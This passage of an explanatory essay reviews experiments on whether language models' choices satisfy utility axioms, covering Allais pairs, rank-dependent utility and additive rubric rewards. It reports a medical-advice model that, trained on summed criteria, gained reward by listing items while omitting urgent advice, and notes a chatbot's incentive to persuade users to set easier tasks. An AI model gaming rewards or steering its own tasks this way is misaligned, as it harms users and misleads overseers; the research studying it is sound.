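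Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to changes of task. If a chatbot maximises its total reward across all its tasks, it has an incentive to persuade its user to set easier ones. They propose giving the chatbot complete preferences about how to carry out a given schedule of tasks, but gaps between outcomes that involve different schedules. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it got. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems. If an agent fills in its gaps as it makes choices, the designers would also have to keep the important ones open.

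### Changing the labels and the menu

Besides ruling out gaps and cycles, a single scale requires that an option keep its utility when its label or the rest of the menu changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this on twelve language models, seven of them open-weight. Each model chose between investment portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations (a measure of risk) of 10% to 55%, and had to answer immediately with a single letter. The table shows the range of the models' average scores, where 1 is perfect.

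| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually goes from worse than a fixed alternative to better, the odds pass through 50–50. | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C. | 0.857 to 1.000 |
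| Valid answers | The model puts all its probability on the letters offered. | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Extra option | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged. | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Identical options | If both letters stand for the same portfolio, each gets half the probability. | 0.000 to 0.836 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 on transitivity, and every other model scored at least 0.957. The paper calls its test for valid answers "completeness", but the test can't detect preferential gaps.

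The test with identical options directly measures the effect of labels and positions. Even the best score, 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a split of about 58% to 42%. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000, so they nearly always chose the same letter. These choices don't affect the user, since both letters lead to the same investment. For the dominance, continuity and transitivity tests, the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so the high scores describe preferences after this correction.

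The failures with an extra option are more serious for anyone who fits a random utility model. In Bradley and Terry's model, the odds between two options depend only on their utilities, so a third option shouldn't affect them. Llama 3.1 8B again had the best score, 0.920, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. Such a change may leave the ranking of the two portfolios intact, but it alters the distance between their utilities. A scale fitted to pairs may therefore give the wrong choice rates when an AI model chooses among more than two options.

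*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* suggests that sensitivity to position causes both failures. The scores support this only weakly, because the correlation between the two tests across the twelve models is about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 with identical options but 0.802 with an extra option.

A single scale still fit choices between two portfolios well. After correcting for position, a simple function of return and risk accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log odds. All twelve models were risk-averse, though how strongly varied nearly fourfold. The study covered only portfolios, so it doesn't show that the same scale would extend to other kinds of choice.

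### Asking for prices in two ways

A model's choices can be free of cycles even when its judgments of how much better one option is than another contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for such contradictions by asking language models for prices. Each model received a short description of a user, such as one whose main priority is a low fare, and judged what flights, apartments or hotel rooms were worth to that user. The answers are therefore judgments on someone else's behalf and don't show what the model itself would choose.

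Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Others gave listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind of question are $300 for a flight listed at $220 and $400 for one listed at $360. The user would gain $80 from the first flight and $40 from the second, so the model's answer to the direct comparison should be that the second fare must fall by $40.

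Ford and colleagues asked six language models 300 questions, 60 about single items and 240 about pairs. They asked each model every question 15 times, in separate conversations. Each of the three types of item had three user descriptions, which gave nine groups of questions. Within each group, they searched for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. Each item could have any value, so the test didn't assume that an item's value is the sum of its attributes' values.

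For all six models, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values fits the answers in every group. The hypothesis failed in all nine groups for five models and in four groups for Qwen 3.6. The table shows the error left by the best fit, as a percentage of the average listed price. It also shows how many times, out of 48 comparisons, the direct comparison of two offers differed significantly from the answers about single items, and how many times the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

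| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Methods differ | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

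Qwen 3.6 had the fewest significant failures but the largest errors for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one conversation to the next, which makes a disagreement of a given size harder to detect.

Ford and colleagues also compared models' direct answers about two offers with the sum of their answers about two smaller steps between those offers. The direct answer and the sum differed significantly in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the change into more steps generally increased the mismatch.

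For flights and apartments, a single scale may be accurate enough for many purposes, since a 4% error on a $360 flight is about $14. The errors for hotels were larger partly because of the study's design. Each hotel group had only three values to fit 23 average answers, while each flight group had 19 values to fit 38, so the flight values could fit contradictory answers more closely. The hotel offers were also extreme, with rooms rated from 0.5 to 5 stars at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night.

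The test assumes that utility is linear in price, so each extra dollar lowers the user's utility by the same amount. But a user on a tight budget might mind an increase from $900 to $1,000 much more than one from $100 to $200. A model that judged such a user correctly could fail the test even if a single utility scale, nonlinear in price, described all its answers. This could matter most for hotels, where prices vary tenfold. The results are strong evidence against a single scale linear in price, but weaker evidence against a single scale of any kind.

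The user descriptions may also be too vague to determine a price. One hotel guest "would pay somewhat more for a clearly better-rated hotel", which fits many valuations, and a language model might use a different one for each kind of question. People's stated prices are also inconsistent and depend on how the question is framed. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unknown whether the language models contradict themselves more than the users they stand in for.

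## Testing whether choices are linear in probabilities

An agent can rank all its options on a single scale without valuing lotteries by their expected utility. For example, it might place extra value on certainty. If utility is linear in probabilities, the utilities of ten outcomes determine the utility of every lottery over those outcomes. Otherwise, we have to measure each lottery separately or use a more complicated formula.

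### From the axioms to a weighted average

For the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the proof in Fishburn in effect converts every lottery over the three cities into a single chance of going to Cardiff.

1. Give Cardiff, the best outcome, a utility of 1, and Amsterdam, the worst, a utility of 0. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst.
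2. Show that a higher chance of Cardiff is always better. Compare a 60% chance of Cardiff with a 40% chance, where the alternative is Amsterdam. The two lotteries differ only in a 20% branch, which leads to Cardiff in one and Amsterdam in the other. The traveller prefers Cardiff, so by independence he prefers the lottery with the 60% chance.
3. Find the chance of Cardiff that is exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. At high chances he prefers the lottery, and at low chances he prefers Bangkok. Continuity ensures that there is a point between the two where he prefers neither. Completeness ensures that he is indifferent there. Without it, he might have a preferential gap all the way from 60% to 85%. Suppose the point is 75%, so Bangkok's utility is 0.75.
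4. Take a lottery that gives Bangkok with probability 50%, Cardiff with 20% and Amsterdam with 30%. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the equally good 75% chance of Cardiff leaves the lottery exactly as good as before.
5. Multiply out the chances. The Bangkok branch now contributes 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, so the total chance of Cardiff is 57.5%. This step assumes that only the overall probabilities matter.

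The result, 0.575, is also the lottery's expected utility: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The traveller prefers whichever lottery converts into the higher chance of Cardiff (step 2), so he prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The method works for any finite number of outcomes, but lotteries with unbounded payoffs need further conditions.

### The Allais pairs

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais designed two pairs of lotteries to challenge independence.

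| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because the chances are almost equal and the prize in D is much larger. No expected-utility agent can make both choices. If it prefers A to B, then:

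u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives:

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Adding 0.89 u($0) to both sides gives:

0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0)

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side that of D, so the agent must prefer C to D. Aversion to risk in money can't explain the usual choices, because the argument holds for any utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, choosing A requires the utility of $1 million to be above 10/11, or about 0.91, and choosing D requires it to be below that.

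The effect doesn't depend on enormous prizes. Fishburn describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people similar choices. Of them, 80% preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair has the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility agent would choose the same way in both.

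### Preferences that are not linear in probabilities

The simplest way to accommodate these choices is to replace each probability with a weight, such as its square, but this leads to absurd choices. An agent with utility equal to money would value an even chance of $100 or $101 at 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101, or about 50, so it would prefer a sure $100 even though the gamble never pays less.

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this problem by weighting the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. With the outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the formula is:

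U = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and w turns that chance into a weight. Expected utility is the special case where w(p) = p (*Could It Have Fit Anything?*, 2026).

Suppose w(p) = p², and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Option A is worth 0.5. Option B is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.495, so the agent chooses A over B. Option C is worth 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006, and option D is worth 0.10² × 1, or 0.01, so the agent chooses D over C.

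The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility has the same form. She interprets w as the agent's attitude to risk and argues that a rational agent can have a nonlinear w. In the economist Menahem Yaari's version, utility equals the amount of money and w accounts for all the agent's caution. Such an agent is linear in quantity but not in probabilities, the reverse of an agent with Cramer's square-root utility.

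Weighted utility, another alternative, gives each outcome an importance as well as a utility. It multiplies each probability by the outcome's importance and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose winning nothing has an importance of 3, both prizes have an importance of 1, and $1 million has a utility of 0.8. Then A is worth 0.8 and B about 0.796, while C is worth about 0.032 and D about 0.036, which again fits the usual choices.

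Even a non-linear agent can look linear over a small range of probabilities. Mark Machina showed in 1982 that if an agent's preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities, then near any given lottery they are approximately those of an expected-utility agent, though that agent's utilities can differ from lottery to lottery. In the example with w(p) = p², the agent chooses between A and B as if $1 million were worth 95% as much as $5 million, which is above the 91% threshold. Between C and D, it chooses as if $1 million were worth only 68% as much, which is below the threshold. A test that uses only lotteries with similar probabilities could therefore miss the non-linearity.

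In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that satisfies independence and the other axioms, but not continuity, still maximises expected utility, though its utility can be a list of numbers instead of a single one. The agent compares the first numbers and uses later ones only to break ties. Suppose a chatbot first minimises the chance of a catastrophe and then maximises expected helpfulness. It would prefer an answer with a helpfulness of 2 and no chance of catastrophe to one with a helpfulness of 10 and a one-in-a-million chance. A weighted sum could reproduce this choice by giving a catastrophe a penalty of more than 8 million. For a one-in-a-billion chance, the penalty would have to exceed 8 billion. No finite penalty is large enough for every probability above zero.

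No finite experiment can distinguish such a strict priority from a very large penalty. Fishburn found almost no experimental evidence of people violating continuity. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports perfect continuity scores, but its test compared investment portfolios and not catastrophes, so it doesn't establish that AI preferences satisfy continuity when a catastrophe is possible.

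### Whether violating independence is irrational

The usual defence of independence divides each lottery into two stages. Imagine a bag of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A and C pay $1 million, while B and D pay $5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the other. Suppose someone draws a ticket and first reveals only whether its number is above 11. If it is, the choice within each pair made no difference. If it isn't, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. An agent that prefers A to B and D to C is therefore letting its choice depend on the prize for tickets 12 to 100, which its choice can't affect.

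An agent that violates independence may also pay for something it could have for free. Suppose an agent makes the same choices as most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants. It enters a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it can take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the game starts, it prefers to plan on the gamble, because it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. But it foresees that it will take the sure $3,000 if it reaches the second stage, so it pays a small fee to commit itself to the gamble. An agent that stuck to its plan would not have to pay. As with Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences, the dispute is over whether a rational agent can let earlier plans affect a later choice.

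Allais rejected the two-stage argument because he thought people should judge a lottery as a whole. Splitting option A into two branches hides the fact that it is certain. Describing a lottery in stages can also change people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. In another version, people had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose beforehand between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 in that stage. Most chose the $30, although the overall chances were the same as in the first version. Fishburn finds independence attractive when the payoffs actually occur in stages, but not when the lotteries are unrelated.

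Another reply is that the usual analysis describes the outcomes too narrowly. Ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain $3,000 than for someone who lost a long shot. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) adds what the agent would have received from other choices to the description of each outcome, and shows that the usual choices can then satisfy independence. Similarly, someone may prefer tossing a coin for a prize to giving it outright to either of two equally deserving people, because the toss is fairer.

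This reply makes utilities harder to fit, because the utility of "nothing" now depends on what the agent turned down. Researchers also have to decide what belongs in an outcome before they run the test, because if they could add any detail they liked, no choice would ever count as a violation.

### Separating noise from non-linearity

Random variation in choices can look like a violation of independence. Suppose an expected-utility agent gives a sure $3,000 a utility 1 higher than an 80% chance of $4,000, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It will take the sure $3,000 about 73% of the time. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in utility by four, so the agent will choose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000 about 56% of the time. If an experimenter asks each question once, the agent will show the Allais pattern, choosing the sure $3,000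 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, 32% of the time. It will show the opposite pattern 15% of the time.

This bias depends on the source of the noise. If the utilities of the prizes vary from one answer to the next, the noise shrinks along with the chances, so the choice rates stay the same. If each lottery has separate noise, as in the example, the rates differ.

A more reliable test checks whether the option an agent chooses more than half the time in the first pair corresponds to the one it chooses more than half the time in the second. The agent with rates of 73% and 56% passes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that this test works under several models of noise.

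An earlier survey of 143 experiments on people found Kahneman and Tversky's pattern in 78% of them. With the majority test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found it in 41% and the reverse pattern in 7%. In newer experiments with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, each pattern appeared in 10% of cases. People therefore do violate independence, but how often they do so depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenter chooses.

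### Lotteries in *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering* tested linearity by treating lotteries as additional outcomes. The researchers asked language models to choose between options that included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They used these choices to fit a utility to each lottery, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has a fitted utility of −1, the lottery's should be 0 if choices are linear in probabilities. If it is 0.3 instead, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in language models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

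The researchers also used implicit lotteries, which describe an uncertain event without giving probabilities. One such event was a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. Its utility should be an average over the possible candidates. Here too, more capable models had smaller errors, with a correlation of about −0.68 between error and MMLU score.

These results suggest that larger models come closer to expected utility, but the experiments test linearity and the noise model together. The fitted distances between sure outcomes depend on how consistently a model chooses, while the distances in expected utility theory come from choices between lotteries. These two sets of distances can differ even for an agent that satisfies all four axioms.

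The agent on Cramer's scale is indifferent between $25 and a coin flip for $100 or $0, but $40 feels to it halfway between $0 and $100. If its choice rates reflect how far apart the amounts feel, a random utility model that assigns 0 to $0 and 1 to $100 would assign 0.5 to $40 and less to $25, perhaps 0.35. It would also assign 0.35 to the coin flip, since the agent finds it exactly as good as $25. The flip's expected utility, calculated from the fitted utilities of $0 and $100, is 0.5, so the test would report an error of 0.15 even though the agent is linear in probabilities. The wrong noise model can also hide real non-linearity.

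Smaller models may also have larger errors because their choices are less consistent, which makes every fitted utility less precise. With implicit lotteries, we also don't know how likely the language model thinks each result is, so an error could come from its forecast of the election rather than from how it values uncertain outcomes.

### Axiom tests and newer models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms separately. To test continuity, they asked language models to choose between a sure $20 and a lottery over $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure $20 to the lottery only once. To test independence, they checked whether a model's preference between two lotteries stayed the same when they mixed both with a third. In their example, one option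 has a 67% chance of paying $30, the other has a 67% chance of paying $20, and both pay $10 otherwise.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that didn't. But the independence test is easier than it looks, because the prompt told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model could pass by following that instruction and calculating the average payoff. In the example, it didn't need to calculate, because the chances are the same and $30 is more than $20. An agent that made the usual Allais choices would also answer correctly.

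Tak and colleagues did not give this instruction in their later experiments on risk. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, its choices between gambles and guaranteed sums closely followed expected payoffs, and its fitted probability weights were nearly linear. But when the researchers told the model to pretend that it was afraid, it almost never gambled, and the fitted weights fell far below the stated probabilities. The experiments therefore provide evidence that the model's choices are linear in probabilities under neutral prompts, but not that this is a fixed trait of the model.

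Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people versions of three choices between gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For leading models designed for conversation, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility.

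When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, the leading models moved away from maximising expected payoffs. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones.

An agent that always maximises its expected payoff satisfies independence, so the reasoning models' high correlations are evidence of linearity, though only for three choices between gambles. A low correlation isn't evidence against linearity, because a risk-averse expected-utility agent would also turn down some gambles with a higher expected payoff.

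It is less clear whether the reasoning models' linearity extends beyond money. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open-weight models and found that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between those that maximised expected payoffs and those that didn't. A model can multiply $100 by 0.7, but a 70% chance of a new species being discovered in the Amazon gives it no payoff to multiply. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* doesn't resolve this, because its test of "independence" is whether adding a third portfolio changes the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, which is a different condition from independence for lotteries.

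A more informative test would use Allais pairs built from outcomes without a price, without telling the model what to maximise. Some probabilities should be close to 0% and 100%, where certainty could matter most. Researchers should avoid the famous Allais numbers, which a model may recognise from its training data. They should present each pair in both orders and compare the majority choices. Ten answers in each order would often be too few, since distinguishing a choice rate of 56% from an even split takes about 250 answers. If the majorities conflict, researchers can fit a rank-dependent function and test whether it predicts held-out choices between lotteries better than expected utility does.

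## Testing whether attributes add up

Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, its utility for an outcome may not be the sum of its utilities for the outcome's attributes. Economists encounter this problem with shopping baskets, where the attributes are amounts of different goods.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose two farms sell identical potatoes, one in 2 kg bags and the other in 1 kg bags. A shopper who cares only about the total weight gives x large bags and y small bags a utility of 2x + y. She will always trade one large bag for two small ones, however many of each she already has. Goods that a shopper will always trade at the same rate are called perfect substitutes, and a linear utility function over goods treats all of them this way. She buys only from the farm that offers more utility per dollar. If large bags cost $3 and small ones $2, she buys only large bags, and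 if the price of large bags rises above $4, she buys only small ones.

Left and right shoes are perfect complements. Someone with five left shoes and two right ones has two pairs, so another left shoe adds nothing, while another right shoe makes a third pair. The utility is the number of left shoes or right shoes, whichever is smaller, and no fixed weights on the two can reproduce it.

### Three conditions on attributes

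Each attribute of a chatbot's answer can add value on its own, add value only in combination with others, or fall somewhere in between. Suppose a company scores answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for clarity, so that (10, 0) is an accurate answer that nobody can understand.

The weakest condition is preferential independence. A set of attributes is preferentially independent if the agent's ranking of options that differ only in those attributes never depends on the levels of the others. An agent violates this condition if it prefers a confident tone when an answer is correct but a less confident one when the answer is wrong. Debreu showed in 1960 that if at least three attributes matter, preferences are continuous, and every set of attributes is preferentially independent, then one can rank all options that involve no risk by scoring each attribute separately and adding the scores.

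If two attributes add up, the trade-offs between them must also be consistent with each other. Suppose raising accuracy from 2 to 4 exactly makes up for a fall in clarity from 5 to 3, and raising accuracy from 4 to 6 exactly makes up for a fall in clarity from 7 to 5. Then raising accuracy from 2 to 6 must exactly make up for a fall in clarity from 7 to 3.

Additive independence, which Fishburn calls value independence, is stronger because it also covers lotteries. To test it, offer the agent two coin flips:

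- The first gives an answer scoring (10, 10) or one scoring (0, 0).
- The second gives an answer scoring (10, 0) or one scoring (0, 10).

Each criterion has the same chance of each score in both flips, so an agent that adds up separate scores must be indifferent between them. An agent that multiplies accuracy by clarity values the first flip at 50 and the second at 0. It would still pass many tests where the outcomes are certain, because multiplying positive scores ranks answers in the same order as adding their logarithms.

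A weighted sum also requires a constant trade-off rate, so that a point of accuracy is always worth the same number of points of clarity. Preferences can meet this condition and still fail the coin-flip test. A shopper who values x potatoes from one farm and y identical potatoes from another at √(x + y) will always trade them one for one, but she prefers ten potatoes for certain to an even chance of twenty or none. She would therefore prefer a flip between ten potatoes from one farm and ten from the other to a flip between ten from each and none from either.

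The coin flips also matter in training. If a company trains a chatbot to maximise the average of accuracy plus clarity, a chatbot that alternates between perfect and useless answers gets the same average score as one that alternates between accurate but unclear answers (10, 0) and clear but inaccurate ones (0, 10). Users may strongly prefer one of these chatbots. Researchers can test this by offering people, or a language model, a choice between the two flips with real answers. They should repeat the test with other scores, such as 3 and 7, because an agent could be indifferent between one pair of flips by coincidence.

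### A balanced answer that no weights select

Suppose the company must choose among three answers whose scores for accuracy and clarity are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so the balanced answer never wins, even though neither of the other answers matches or beats it on both criteria.

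An even mix of the two extreme answers averages (5, 5), which is better on both criteria than the balanced answer's (4, 4). A weighted sum values the mix and its average equally, so adjusting the weights only switches the choice from one extreme to the other. If the balanced answer scored (6, 6), it would win with any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Other rules can select the balanced answer:

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Choice |
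|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Either extreme |
| Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | (10, 0) |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | (4, 4) |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Sum, or 0 if accuracy is below 3 | 10 | 0 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Sum, or 0 if either score is below 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | (4, 4) |

The sum of square roots is still additive, but each extra point on a criterion adds less than the one before. Choosing the balanced answer therefore rules out a weighted sum of these scores, but not additivity.

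The product and the minimum differ in how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. An answer scoring (9, 2) beats one scoring (4, 4) under the product, 18 to 16, but loses under the minimum, 2 to 4. A threshold prevents a strong score from making up for a failing one, but it makes utility jump at the cutoff. Under the last rule in the table, (3, 3) is worth 6 and (2.9, 10) is worth 0.

*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) suggests choosing between these rules by asking whether an option that fails completely on one condition but does very well on all the others is still in contention. If it isn't, the formula should multiply by that condition; otherwise, the condition can be one term in a sum. The score for a medical answer might then be correctness × (clarity + warmth), so that warmth can make up for a lack of clarity but not for a wrong diagnosis. Marom found that language models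 recommended films better when told to maximise a product than when given ordinary instructions. The experiment didn't test a sum, so it doesn't show that multiplying caused the improvement.

### How training systems combine criteria

Many companies and researchers train language models with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, scores the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into a reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the scores as the default. It also points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If a judge typically gives 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion changes the total four times as much.

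The clearest evidence against the additive default comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

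The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Even a paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the last two edits had almost no effect. A model could therefore raise its reward by mentioning more items while leaving out the most important advice.

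When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, the model recovered about a third of its loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening its answers by 42% made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the loss. They are weaker evidence that the criteria must be met jointly, because the model recovered nearly 40% of the loss when the judge scored the whole checklist at once.

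The researchers' full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1, and the score on the type of rubric used in training reached 35.0. An AI judge did the scoring, so these figures don't directly measure what physicians would think of the answers. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one, so training on summed criteria doesn't always make answers worse.

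Grouping discourages padding, but it also gives a weak model little reward for partial progress. Meeting a criterion always earns the same number of points in a weighted sum, but in a group it earns points only if the answer also meets all the others. If a model meets all the other criteria 5% of the time, and its successes are independent, learning to meet the remaining one earns only 5% of the group's points on average.

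Other systems keep the sum but restrict it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more. An answer with essential scores of 0.9 and 0.9 would get no reward, while one with 1 and 0.5 would keep its reward. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent violates a strict criterion within it. It then takes a weighted average of the dimension scores, so a high score on one dimension can still partly offset a penalty on another.

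Some systems use a statistical model or the judge itself to combine the verdicts on individual criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality. On hard criteria in medicine and science, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than a standard training method. In the usual form of such a model, the estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, but the weights reflect how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tested giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The judge can then treat criteria as complements, but no list of weights shows how it combines them.

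### Additive fits to language models' choices

Researchers have to infer from a language model's choices how it combines the attributes of its options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The researchers fitted the choices with a weighted sum of these attributes, plus random noise as in Bradley and Terry's model.

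The researchers measured fit by how much more probable the linear utility function made the recorded choices than a baseline that ignored the attributes. On this scale, 0 is no improvement and 1 is a perfect fit. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.92. These scores are not the share of choices predicted correctly, and the researchers calculated them on the same choices they used to fit the weights. They also included no interaction terms, which would let the value of one attribute depend on another. The linear functions therefore describe the larger models' choices well, but the scores don't test whether the attributes add up.

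Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives a willingness to pay. GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to pay about HK$1,349 for club access, compared with HK$437 for guests in an earlier study. But when the researchers shortened the description of the club, the estimates for all three language models fell by almost half. The weights therefore depend on the length of an attribute's description as well as on the attribute.

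The weights also changed with the user. When told the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. When Gemini was told the user's company was paying, its estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, though no room cost more than HK$3,200. Neither change violates additivity, since different users should have different weights, but one set of weights can't describe Gemini's choices for everyone.

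Predicting new choices is a stricter test. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) fitted additive functions to language models' choices between pairs of New York hotels, then used them to predict choices among five hotels. For the five language models tested, the predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Kireyev didn't include interactions either, so the errors could come from interactions, noise, a tendency to choose certain positions in the list, or the longer list itself. The additive part was often not linear. For ten of the 21 language models that responded to price, a curve with diminishing sensitivity fitted better than a straight line.

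In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how well a weighted sum of attributes predicts choices and whether the attributes interact. They described drugs, policies and software by four attributes, each low, medium or high, and fitted the choices of four language models with and without reasoning. The weighted sum predicted 80.4% of choices in new pairs, compared with 69.2% for a sum with equal weights. A lookup table, which can capture interactions because it can give each combination of attribute differences its own choice rate, predicted 80.6%.

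Much of the remaining error was probably noise. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem or changed its layout, two answers to it agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that ignores the layout could therefore have predicted at most about 85% of the answers.

The small gain from the lookup table suggests that interactions mattered little, but the table couldn't detect all of them because it used only the differences between two options' levels, not the levels themselves. For example, an agent that multiplies two attributes, each with levels numbered 1 to 3, prefers (2, 2) to both (1, 3) and (3, 1), since 4 is more than 3. In both pairs, one option is a level higher on the first attribute and a level lower on the second. The agent picks that option in the first pair, where it is (2, 2), and rejects it in the second, where it is (3, 1), but the table has to predict the same choice rate for both.

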